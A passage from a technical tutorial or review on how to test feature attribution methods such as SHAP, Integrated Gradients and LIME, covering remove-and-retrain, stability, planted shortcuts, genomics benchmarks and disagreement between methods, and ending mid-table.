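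Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary pictures, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on pictures damaged the same way reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 lost percentage points came from missing information, and the rest came from showing the network pictures unlike those it was trained on.

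The reverse can happen on insertion curves. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that black images with no content can produce high confidence. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics.

One defence is that an attribution describes a program, as Janzing and colleagues argued, and a program has an output for any input. This defence is reasonable for the loan model, where an applicant with no debt or no missed payments is ordinary. It is much weaker for pixels or genes because they vary together.

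Testers can reduce the damage by choosing a gentler replacement, as Binder and colleagues did when they replaced patches of a picture with a blurred copy. But *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods on these tests changed with the replacement. It is safer to run the test with at least two replacements, and to distrust the result if the winning method changes between them.

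### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more expensive solution called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top t percent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy A(t) on the altered test images.
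4. Repeat for several values of t. The faster A(t) falls, the better the attribution.

Retraining lets the new model learn that the grey areas carry no information. In a check on artificial data, only 4 of 16 features were informative, and the researchers ranked those four last. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed the 12 uninformative features.

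On real photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random choice of pixels. Only methods that squared many noisy estimates before averaging them, or took their variance, did clearly better. The study required 540 altered datasets and five networks trained from scratch for each condition, so many teams could not run the full procedure.

ROAR also tests a different model from the one that produced the attribution. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too. But accuracy may not fall even when the original model relied on the removed features. If a model reads only x1, and x2 is an exact copy, as in the earlier example, removing x1 does not lower accuracy after retraining, because the new model can learn from x2. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit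 and recommend looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once the last copy is removed.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a more serious objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant meant to fix some of ROAR's weaknesses. This is probably because blurred maps select solid blocks of pixels for removal. Removing a block can hide a bird's whole head, while removing scattered pixels leaves enough of the image for a network to fill in the rest.

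Song and colleagues also give a short proof. Suppose the correct label is the result of the first of two coin flips, and an attribution correctly identifies the coin the model uses. A rule that always picks the first coin contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing the first coin always removes the information needed to predict the label. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which features carry information in the data than which ones a particular model uses.

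### Repeating the attribution

Stability tests repeat the attribution with a different random seed, a slightly different input or a model trained on different data. They don't require anyone to judge which features matter.

Seeds matter because LIME and most SHAP tools rely on random sampling. Suppose a program estimates the loan applicant's Shapley values from random orders of the three features. With one order, the score for debt is either 0.5 or 4.5. With 100 orders, it is usually close to 2.5, but about one run in ten still ranks short history above debt. Drawing more samples remedies this kind of instability. With 400 orders, only about one run in 200 ranks short history above debt.

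For small input changes, a common measure is maximum sensitivity:

max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over inputs x′ close to x

where φ(x) is the list of scores for x. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, estimated both from 20 altered copies of each case, and report the maximum because a good average can hide one large jump.

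However, a large jump in attribution is sometimes correct. The earlier model outputs the smaller of two numbers. When its inputs change from 1 and 1.01 to 1.01 and 1, Integrated Gradients moves all the credit from the first number to the second, although the output stays at 1. The Shapley values do not change. Integrated Gradients fails a stability test here because it reflects a real change in which input the model outputs.

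The broadest recent test of stability across training data is by Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*. They used gene activity from 6,248 tumour samples to predict survival in 15 types of cancer. For each type, they trained 50 neural networks on different subsets of the patients, applied six methods to every network and compared the top 100 genes. Their measure was the Kuncheva index, which corrects for chance:

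(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n)

Here r is the number of genes that two lists share, k is the length of each list and n is the total number of genes. With k = 100 and n = 2,000, two random lists share five genes on average, which gives an index of 0.

Permutation importance, which shuffles one gene's values among patients and measures the loss of accuracy, had a median index of about 0.02, or about seven shared genes, which is hardly more than chance. The five methods that use the network's gradients or layers were far more stable. For lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) had a median above 0.41, or about 44 shared genes. More than half of the list still differed from one network to the next, although the networks' training sets overlapped heavily.

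All six methods explained the same networks, so their results must differ because of the methods themselves. Zuo and colleagues blame unrealistic inputs, since shuffling one gene breaks its correlation with other genes. Alternatively, the network may get the lost information from those correlated genes, which would leave most importance scores close to zero and let noise determine the ranking. The study does not distinguish between the two explanations.

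Zuo and colleagues also suggest using stability as a stand-in for biological validity. More stable lists contained more genes that individually predict survival, even after adjusting for the networks' accuracy. This is useful evidence about these six methods, but stability is not a general test of truth, because a program that printed the same 100 genes every time would score a perfect 1. Stability and accuracy were strongly linked for lower-grade glioma and uterine cancer, but the link was weak or not statistically significant for others, including colorectal and stomach cancer. Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets and likewise found that more accurate models do not always have better explanations.

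### When the metrics disagree

Different tests can give very different results for the same method, such as Guided Backprop. It failed the original randomisation test but passed on Yona and Greenfeld's images. It did no better than choosing pixels at random on ROAR, but clearly beat Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the picture.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the bank Capital One ranked explanations of tabular models with three metrics and found little agreement among the metrics. One metric, PGI, adds noise to the top k features and measures how much the prediction changes. Another, ablation, alters features in order of their scores and tracks the model's accuracy. The third compares the overall shape of one method's explanations with that of other methods' explanations.

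Researchers also took explanations known to be correct and shuffled a growing share of them among the cases. A working metric's score should get steadily worse as that share grows, but only ablation's score did.

PGI was sensitive to its settings as well. On a dataset of spam emails, the best-scoring baseline for Integrated Gradients changed twice as k increased, once above 11 features and again above 41. With one type of noise, random scores did better on PGI than a real attribution.

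Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this conflict is legitimate. They rewrote eight faithfulness metrics in a common form and found that each one tests a different claim. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the top features go. Sufficiency measures how little it drops when only those features stay. Infidelity checks whether the scores predict the size of the change:

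average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

where I is the change made to the input. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite ways.

In the loan model, gradient times input scores better on comprehensiveness for one feature (a drop of 4.5 against 3), but Shapley values score better on sufficiency (a remaining score of 3 against 0.5). Either method can have the lower infidelity, depending on which changes are averaged. If the tester removes one feature at a time, the error is 0 for gradient times input and 2.67 for Shapley values. Over all seven possible groups of features, the error is 4.57 for gradient times input and 2.29 for Shapley values.

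This explains disagreements about what to measure, but some of Barr and colleagues' results look like measurement failures, because no reasonable definition of faithfulness would rank random scores above an attribution that carries real information about the model. Metrics for other kinds of explanation have similar problems. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness metrics for written explanations disagreed on an average of 48% of cases in one question-answering dataset.

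### Setting a random control

A deletion area of 8.25 has to be compared with the areas that random rankings get. For the loan applicant, three of the six possible orders score 8.25 or better, so a random order would do at least as well as the Shapley order half the time. On insertion, the Shapley order is the best of the six. But one applicant with three features can never give convincing evidence, because a random order has a one in six chance of being the best. A lender would have to run the test on many applicants.

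The control takes little extra work:

1. For each input, draw a few hundred random rankings of the same features. If the attribution treats several columns as one feature, the random rankings must do so too.
2. Run them through exactly the same test, with the same baseline and the same number of removals.
3. Record the share of random rankings that do as well as the attribution or better.
4. Average that share over many inputs. A useless attribution will come out at about one half or higher.

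In images, the shape of the removed region also affects accuracy. When Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels from pictures of birds and retrained, accuracy was 71%. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, it was 28%. An attribution that highlights solid regions could easily beat randomly scattered pixels even if it reflects nothing about the model, so it should be compared with random blocks of a similar size, or with a map that the same method produced for a different picture. Hooker and colleagues added an edge detector as a second control, which catches methods that merely trace outlines.

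If random rankings score better on a test than an attribution known to be correct, the test is faulty. Barr and colleagues could check for this on linear models, where the correct attribution is known.

### Matching the test to the use

| Use of the attribution | Suitable test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out methods that ignore the model | Randomisation | Noise also passes |
| Naming the one feature whose removal changes the score most | Drop after the first removal | Depends on the baseline |
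| Showing that a short list of features accounts for most of the score | Insertion, or keeping only the top features | Unrealistic inputs |
| Splitting a score into parts | Infidelity over many groups of features | Depends on which groups are included |
| Finding features that carry information, such as marker genes | Retraining, and stability across data folds | Copies of a feature hide its importance |
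| Giving the same person the same reasons twice | Stability across seeds and small input changes | A constant list also passes |

When a decision depends on a threshold, a better test may be to count how many features must be removed before the decision changes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses a measure of this kind. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 4, the refusal is reversed after one removal when features are removed in gradient order, and after two in Shapley order.

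Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value, relative to an approved applicant. If the approved applicant has a value of zero for all three features, a notice with room for one reason would list missed payments. But these notices are also supposed to help people improve their applications, and the refused applicant would gain most from paying off debt. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting justifies some choices in the bank's procedure but does not settle others.

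A lender should choose the test, the baseline and the number of features before comparing methods. Pereira and colleagues count nine faithfulness metrics in Quantus, an open-source testing library, so a lender who chose the test afterwards could easily find one on which a favourite method scores best.

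## Testing methods where the right answer is known

A deletion test can compare two attributions, but it needs no correct answer and supplies none. To find out whether an attribution is correct, a tester can build a case with a known answer. The work has three steps:

1. Generate data from a known rule, or plant a shortcut in real data, such as a watermark on every training image of one class. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.
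2. Train a model, change the planted feature and check that the model's output changes too.
3. Compute the attribution and see whether it gives the feature the right score.

### Checking that the model uses the planted feature

Testers who skip the second step may reject a faithful attribution. Suppose a tester generates loan applicants from the rule 3a + 4bc + 0.5b, but everyone with debt (b = 1) has a short credit history (c = 1) and everyone without debt has a long one. Then b and c are always equal, so the simpler formula 3a + 4.5b fits every record perfectly. A model that learns this formula ignores credit history, so the correct attribution is (3, 4.5, 0). A tester who expected the rule's Shapley values, (3, 2.5, 2), would mark it wrong. The tester can detect the problem by changing only credit history, because the rule's score falls by 4 while the model's output stays the same.

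Real models also ignore some patterns in their training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. To test whether a model relied on such patterns, they removed each pattern from a text while keeping its meaning, then measured how much the model's prediction changed. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, but confirmed only six for RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data. They confirmed none in a sentiment task.

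Researchers can also check too little before deciding what the right answer is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Their network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so they treated the background as the correct answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it did well on backgrounds alone and also on animals alone. An attribution that highlighted the bird might therefore have been right.

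One test design limits how well the original features can predict the label. Researchers take photographs of two bird species, reassign the labels at random, and alter every image whose new label is positive, for instance by adding a watermark. If each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise, a model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5 that is 50%, so a model that gets 95% on a large test set must be using the watermark.

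### Answers from a rule

The surest way to know how a model works is to write it by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks that each carry out one known operation. Every method they tried did well on a weighted sum. Another network treated zero as a meaningful value, like a heart rate of zero. Gradient times input had a mean squared error of 11.9 on this network because it gives any feature with the value zero a score of zero. Integrated Gradients had no error.

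The same tests exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. Its version of DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, gave large scores to irrelevant features. Lee and colleagues reduced the error from 62.9 to 0 by applying DeepLIFT to the logits and correcting a normalisation step. An engineer looking at attributions of a real model would probably have missed the fault.

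In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested five methods on trained networks. Each of three artificial datasets had 5,000 records and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. The label followed a linear rule in the first dataset, a mix of curves and products in the second, and mostly products of two features in the third, like debt and short history in the loan model. Katakam repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

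One of the five methods, AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own. It scores feature j as

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (gM)ⱼ

where g is the gradient at the input, x′ⱼ is the feature's average and M is a matrix that summarises the gradients over the whole training set. M strengthens directions in which the model's output often varies and removes the weakest ones. In the results below, the first number is the rank correlation with the known answer, and the second is the share of the attribution that went to irrelevant features.

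| Method | Linear | Curves and products | Mostly products |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 7% | 0.52 / 24% | 0.53 / 40% |
| LIME | 0.70 / 17% | 0.36 / 62% | 0.23 / 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 16% | 0.51 / 41% | 0.47 / 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 / 25% | 0.40 / 45% | 0.43 / 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 / 30% | 0.40 / 46% | 0.43 / 54% |

AGOP-IxG scored best on both measures throughout. On a third measure, the share of truly important features that a method identified, LIME scored highest on the linear data (0.915 against 0.895) and SHAP tied on the second dataset. LIME, which fits a linear model, did badly when the rule was not linear. It put 62% and 63% of its weight on irrelevant features, only slightly less than the 70% to 75% that would result from giving all 20 features equal scores.

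The ranking changed on real data. Katakam ran the remove-and-retrain test on income and credit card default records, and the five methods' areas differed by less than 0.01. Integrated Gradients was narrowly best on incomes and LIME on defaults, while AGOP-IxG came last on incomes and third on defaults. Katakam concludes that no single method dominates.

Even the lead on artificial data is less certain than the table suggests, because the correct answers came from the rule and not from the networks. The networks fitted every training label, including those changed by random noise, so they had probably learned to use some irrelevant features. An attribution that faithfully included those features would score lower, whereas AGOP-IxG filters out much of this detail. On the two non-linear datasets, Katakam also computed the correct answer as gradient times input on the rule. For the loan applicant,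 this would give (3, 4.5, 4), which would have a rank correlation of −0.5 with the exact Shapley values.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the answer from the trained model instead. They remove one part of the input and record the change:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Their images are silhouettes of artificial birds with six parts, such as a beak and wings. The approach relies on including birds with missing parts in the training images, so that a bird with no beak resembles the training data. For tables, they lower one feature by one step out of a hundred. The right answer describes the model, so it is valid even if the model is inaccurate. They report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. However, removing one feature at a time gives (3, 4.5, 4) in the loan model,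 so this test would also penalise exact Shapley values.

### Finding a planted shortcut

Early results with planted backgrounds looked encouraging. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 methods with a map that assigned all attribution to the background. On an image-similarity index where 1 is a perfect match, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, the squaring and variance methods that had done well on remove-and-retrain tests, scored below 0.08. These two ranked first, however, when the researchers weighted the map by each method's own attribution of the empty background. This weighted comparison partly tests each method's consistency with itself.

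In the same study, the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, and attributions did not reveal this fault. Attributions of those images looked much the same whether the model had learned from the right label or the wrong one, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

Attribution methods did worse in tests by Zhou and colleagues, who used random labels to make the right answer more certain. They trained 100 models on images with five kinds of alteration, including watermarks, blur and changes of hue, and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. Almost all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. The region covered 40% of the image, so random scores would have put about 40% of the attribution there. SHAP, the best method, put 69% there on average. The methods often did better when a prediction depended on a watermark's presence than when it depended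 on its absence. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although auditors need the most help with small ones.

Another test used beer reviews altered so that only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label. Some people read attention weights, which a language model computes internally, as attributions. In this test, the two words received 8.6% of the total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

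### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

In all of these experiments, the tester knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the tester doesn't know, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class linked to that signal. They counted a model as clean if fewer than 10% moved for every signal.

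When the researchers knew about the tag, the attributions for hand X-rays matched the expected map fairly well, with similarities of 0.65 to 0.81. All the methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

To imitate an auditor who does not suspect a shortcut, the researchers compared the attributions of a faulty model and a clean one on images without the tag. The similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop, so its maps would give little warning. For the other three methods it was 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers rated as weak similarity. But maps from two clean models might differ just as much, and the maps could not direct an auditor to a tag that was not in the images. They concluded that none of the methods could conclusively detect an unknown shortcut.

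Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that attributions do contain the information but people can't see it. For each of three planted signals in images of simple shapes, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models, then trained a classifier to use attributions to tell the two groups apart. It classified unseen models correctly 72% to 83% of the time, and 84% to 90% of the time when the attributions were for images of the affected class without the signal. This is good evidence that attributions can carry traces of a shortcut even when the image lacks the signal. But the classifier was trained on 70 faulty models with the same signal, so this did not test whether it could detect an unknown shortcut.

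Later work has only partly closed the gap. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes an older technique, SpRAy, that sorts attribution maps into clusters for a person to inspect. An odd cluster can expose a shortcut nobody had thought of, if the person recognises it. The paper's own method builds on *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), which compares the image regions used by the audited model with those used by a model trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as sex. This comparison can reveal unexpected places where a shortcut operates, but the auditor has to name the attribute first.

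Ravuru and Srivastava find candidate patterns from the data rather than from attributions. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. They use statistical tests to discard patterns that do not predict a label, then use the edits described earlier to find which of the remaining patterns the classifier uses. The procedure rediscovered two well-known biases, towards negation and towards sentences that share words, but the language model may have read about both, which weakens this evidence.

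### False alarms on clean models

An attribution can also point to a shortcut that the model does not use. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images and gave them to clean models, which had passed the check for not relying on the tag. The attributions still resembled the map expected from a faulty model, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81. On dog photographs, gradient maps from clean models matched that expected map slightly better (0.76) than those from faulty models (0.71), so someone looking for the tag would have found it in both. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already warned that some methods are more likely than others to give irrelevant features too much credit.

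A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to investigate. The auditor can remove the tag from some images, add it to others and see whether the predictions change. This check is more reliable than the attribution, and anyone who already suspects the tag can run it without computing an attribution. Attributions would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects, but the evidence that they work is weakest for that use.

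### Known binding sites in DNA

In genomics, laboratory measurements can supply the expected answer. Proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA at short patterns called motifs, and earlier experiments have located many of these motifs. In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Shasha Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) trained three DNA models to predict the binding of five such proteins, using about 289,000 sequences. They explained the predictions with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods common in genomics. One of these two, in silico mutagenesis, changes one DNA letter at a time and records the effect on the output.

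The methods disagreed with one another. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373, and one pair had a correlation of −0.021. For the 20 highest-scoring positions, the pair that agreed most had an overlap of 0.494. Zhou, Huang and Li read this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but their measure divides the number of shared positions by the number that appear on either list, so the two methods shared about 13 of their top 20.

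To test whether attributions found the motifs, the researchers took the stretch of DNA with the highest total score and measured how much of it overlapped the mapped site. The results below are for their most accurate model.

| Protein | Why they chose it | Model accuracy | Typical overlap (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 95.0% | Above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | Very short motif | 94.1% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
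| MAX | Long, clear motif | 88.5% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | Binds in DNA rich in G and C | 87.2% | Near 0 |
| TBP | Binds in DNA rich in A and T | 85.3% | Near 0 |

The attributions also did poorly on faithfulness tests. Integrated Gradients was usually best on deletion and insertion, but no method was consistently good. For SP1 and TBP, deleting the top-ranked positions barely lowered the model's output, whichever method ranked them.

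These are serious failures for a biologist who wants to find binding sites. They are weaker evidence of whether the attributions describe the models, because a mapped site shows where the protein binds, which may not be what the model uses. A model could predict SP1 binding from the overall share of G and C, without using the motif. A faithful attribution would then miss the motif, and deleting a few positions would barely change the prediction, however the positions were ranked. Altering only the motif and rerunning the model would show whether the model uses it.

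Published examples can easily hide such failures. Zhou, Huang and Li used a language model to classify 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86% relied on a single explanation method. Most papers showed only one to three successful cases, and a researcher can find that many even for a protein where attributions usually fail.

### Planting an effect in one's own data

Results from artificial tests may not apply to a practitioner's own model. *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that such settings can look primitive but defends them as a laboratory check before deployment. The tests are reasonable for catching faults, since a method that fails on a simple product of two features is unlikely to handle a complicated one. Passing them is weaker evidence that a method will work on another model. When Lee and colleagues trained networks to do the same tasks as their hand-built ones, attribution errors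 were usually larger on the trained networks. But when features cancelled each other out, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built network to 0.060 on the trained one. If results change this much between two networks doing the same task, a ranking from someone else's benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a method.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first try their attribution method on models that are certain to use a known feature. A lender could do this with its own data:

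1. Copy the training data and add a column t, set to 0 or 1 at random. Add 2 points to the recorded risk wherever t = 1, and retrain the same type of model.
2. Flip t for applicants the model has not seen, and leave everything else alone. The score should move by about 2 points. If it moves by only 0.3, the correct attribution for t is about 0.3.
3. Write down the expected attribution before computing it. With a perfect model and t = 1, the applicant's Shapley values are (3, 2.5, 2, 2), and gradient times input gives (3, 4.5, 4, 2).
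4. Train 20 clean copies in which t has no effect on the risk, and record the scores that t gets. These show how large a false alarm can be.
5. Repeat with smaller effects until the score for t no longer stands out from the clean copies.

The planted column has the lowest score, or ties for lowest, in both lists in step 3, so a tester who expected it to rank first would reject two correct methods. The tester also has to allow for interactions. If the extra 2 points apply only to applicants with missed payments, the correct score for t is 1 under Shapley values and 2 under gradient times input.

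*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar test on images. The experimenters added a patch to a growing share of dog photographs, then put the same patch on pictures of ships to check that the model relied on it. As the share grew, the model made more mistakes on the altered ship pictures, and more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside the patch.

A random column is easier to find than most real shortcuts, which tend to be correlated with legitimate features, so the lender should also try a version in which t matches debt in, say, 90% of records. The retrained copy is still a different model from the one in use, and the test covers only the kinds of effect that someone thought to plant. To learn whether its staff could notice an unsuspected shortcut, the lender could have one analyst plant effects in some copies and leave others clean, then have a colleague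 sort them without being told what to look for.

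## Comparing and combining several attributions

Planting an effect means retraining the model, whereas a second attribution method often takes only minutes to run. Many practitioners therefore treat agreement between methods as a check, though it is a weaker one than it looks. When the methods disagree, practitioners have to decide whether to merge the lists, choose one or show them all.

### Six measures of agreement

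Krishna and colleagues turned their interviewees' ideas of disagreement into six measures. Four apply to the top k features, ranked by the absolute value of their scores. The other two apply to any set of features the user cares about.

For the loan applicant, the Shapley values for missed payments, debt and short history are (3, 2.5, 2), so the top two features are missed payments and debt. Gradient times input gives (3, 4.5, 4), so the top two are debt and short history. The last column below gives the average result for two random rankings of three positive scores.

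| Measure | What it counts | Loan example | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | Features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement, k = 2 | Shared features in the same position, divided by k | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement, k = 2 | Shared features with the same sign, divided by k | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement, k = 2 | Shared features with the same position and sign, divided by k | 0 | 0.33 |
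| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | −0.5 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Only debt appears in both top-two lists, second in one and first in the other. The three features have ranks (1, 2, 3) in one ranking and (3, 1, 2) in the other, so the squared differences add up to 6 and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(3 × 8) = −0.5. Of the three pairs of features, only debt and short history come in the same order in both rankings.

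So two correct attributions of one prediction agree less than two randomly shuffled lists would on average. The feature agreement of 0.5 is the lowest possible, because any two pairs chosen from three features share at least one. With k = 3, feature agreement would be 1 for any two lists, because both would contain all three features. A reported agreement score therefore means little without k and the total number of features.

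### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to four datasets: the COMPAS records, 1,000 German loan applicants, a collection of news articles and the ImageNet photographs. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They drew enough samples for each method's scores to stabilize, so random seeds explain little of the disagreement.

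On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad throughout, as did gradient times input with Integrated Gradients. On news sentences, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. Disagreement was about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger.

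Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any other measure is below 0.75. The 0.75 threshold is hard to interpret for COMPAS, where they compared the top five of only seven features. Two random lists of five would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two lists could score below 0.6. The news result is more informative about each method's ranking, but the chance level is very different there. Sentences averaged about 44 words, so random rankings would have a rank agreement of about 0.02.

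In photographs, agreement between methods varied with the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.898. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. This is plausible, since two methods can highlight the same dog and still rank its pixels differently. But the researchers did not run any pair of methods on both regions and pixels, so the choice of methods could also explain the gap. Adding up each gradient method's pixel scores within the regions and comparing the totals would help separate the two explanations.

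### Why methods disagree

Han and colleagues describe attributions as linear fits to the model in different neighbourhoods, which helps explain which pairs of methods agree. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad use inputs with a little random noise added. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients use scaled-down copies of the input. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on or off. The best linear fit to a curved model changes with the neighbourhood, so two methods can each fit well and still give different scores.

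Han and colleagues also suggest a minimum requirement for choosing a method. If the model is linear, some setting of the method's neighbourhood should recover the model exactly. This requirement rules out some methods for some kinds of input, but the user of a non-linear model still has to choose a neighbourhood.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from their different baselines. Suppose a feature adds its own value to the output, and its average value is 2. For three people with values of 1, 2 and 4, a baseline of zero gives scores of 1, 2 and 4, while a baseline at the average gives −1, 0 and 2. The first person's two scores have opposite signs, yet across people the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. Measures that rank the features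 of one person at a time miss this correlation.

Koenen and Wright compared each feature's scores with its known effects across 1,000 simulated cases. With inputs centred on zero and standard encodings for categories, most methods' scores agreed well with the known effects. The plain gradient did poorly because it measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, which is the same in every case if the effect is linear. But when the task was to pick out the 10 of 20 features that affected the outcome, the plain gradient was almost perfect for linear effects.

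Their simulations had no correlated features and no interactions, so they cannot show that baselines are the main cause in general. In the loan example, both lists use a baseline of zeros and disagree only because debt and short history interact. *GRANITE* (2026) deals with such cases by searching for regions of the data where explanations agree. The loan model has two obvious regions. For applicants with a long credit history (c = 0), the formula is 3a + 0.5b, and both Shapley values and one-at-a-time removal give (3, 0.5, 0) to an applicant with missed payments and debt. For applicants with a short history, the lender can use a baseline person who also has one. The formula is then 3a + 4.5b, and both methods give (3, 4.5, 0). Together, the two lists show that debt matters much more when the credit history is short, which no single list for the original applicant could show.

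Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. I.e., a disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings. This seems too strict. The totals of the two loan lists differ by 4 points only because the model combines debt and short history. A disagreement is informative if one knows what differs between the methods, so it helps to change one thing at a time:

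1. Run each method again with a new random seed. If its scores move much, draw more samples before comparing it with anything else.
2. Give both methods the same output to explain, the same feature groups and the same baseline. If the disagreement disappears, these choices caused it.
3. Remove features one at a time, and compare the drops in output with Shapley values for the same baseline. A gap means that some features act jointly.
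4. Compare interventional with conditional Shapley values. A gap that persists with good estimates means that correlations between features affect the scores.

### What agreement is worth

Some methods agree because they perform the same calculation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a network's output backward through its layers to the inputs. Koenen and Wright note that its simplest version gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input on networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative signals. Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no constant terms. An engineer who runs both methods on such a network learns nothing more about it from the second, though the matching scores may confirm that the software works.

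Counting votes among methods has the same problem. In the first section's table, three methods gave the loan applicant (3, 2.5, 2) and two gave (3, 4.5, 4). Adding one-at-a-time removal, which also gives (3, 4.5, 4), makes it a tie. The model has not changed, so the majority reflects only which methods someone chose to run.

Methods that share a bad setting can also agree on a misleading answer. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning sign but notes that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. When the lender used a baseline person who also had debt, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both gave (3, 0, 4), with 0 for debt. This agreement does not show that debt was irrelevant, since clearing it would lower the risk score by 4.5.

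Agreement between attribution methods is even weaker evidence if developers have trained for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. This could be useful if it produces models that are easier to explain, but agreement between the methods used in training is then no longer independent evidence that either method is faithful.

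A second method is most useful when it differs from the first in an assumption that might matter. The table below gives some examples.

| Pair to compare | What differs | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
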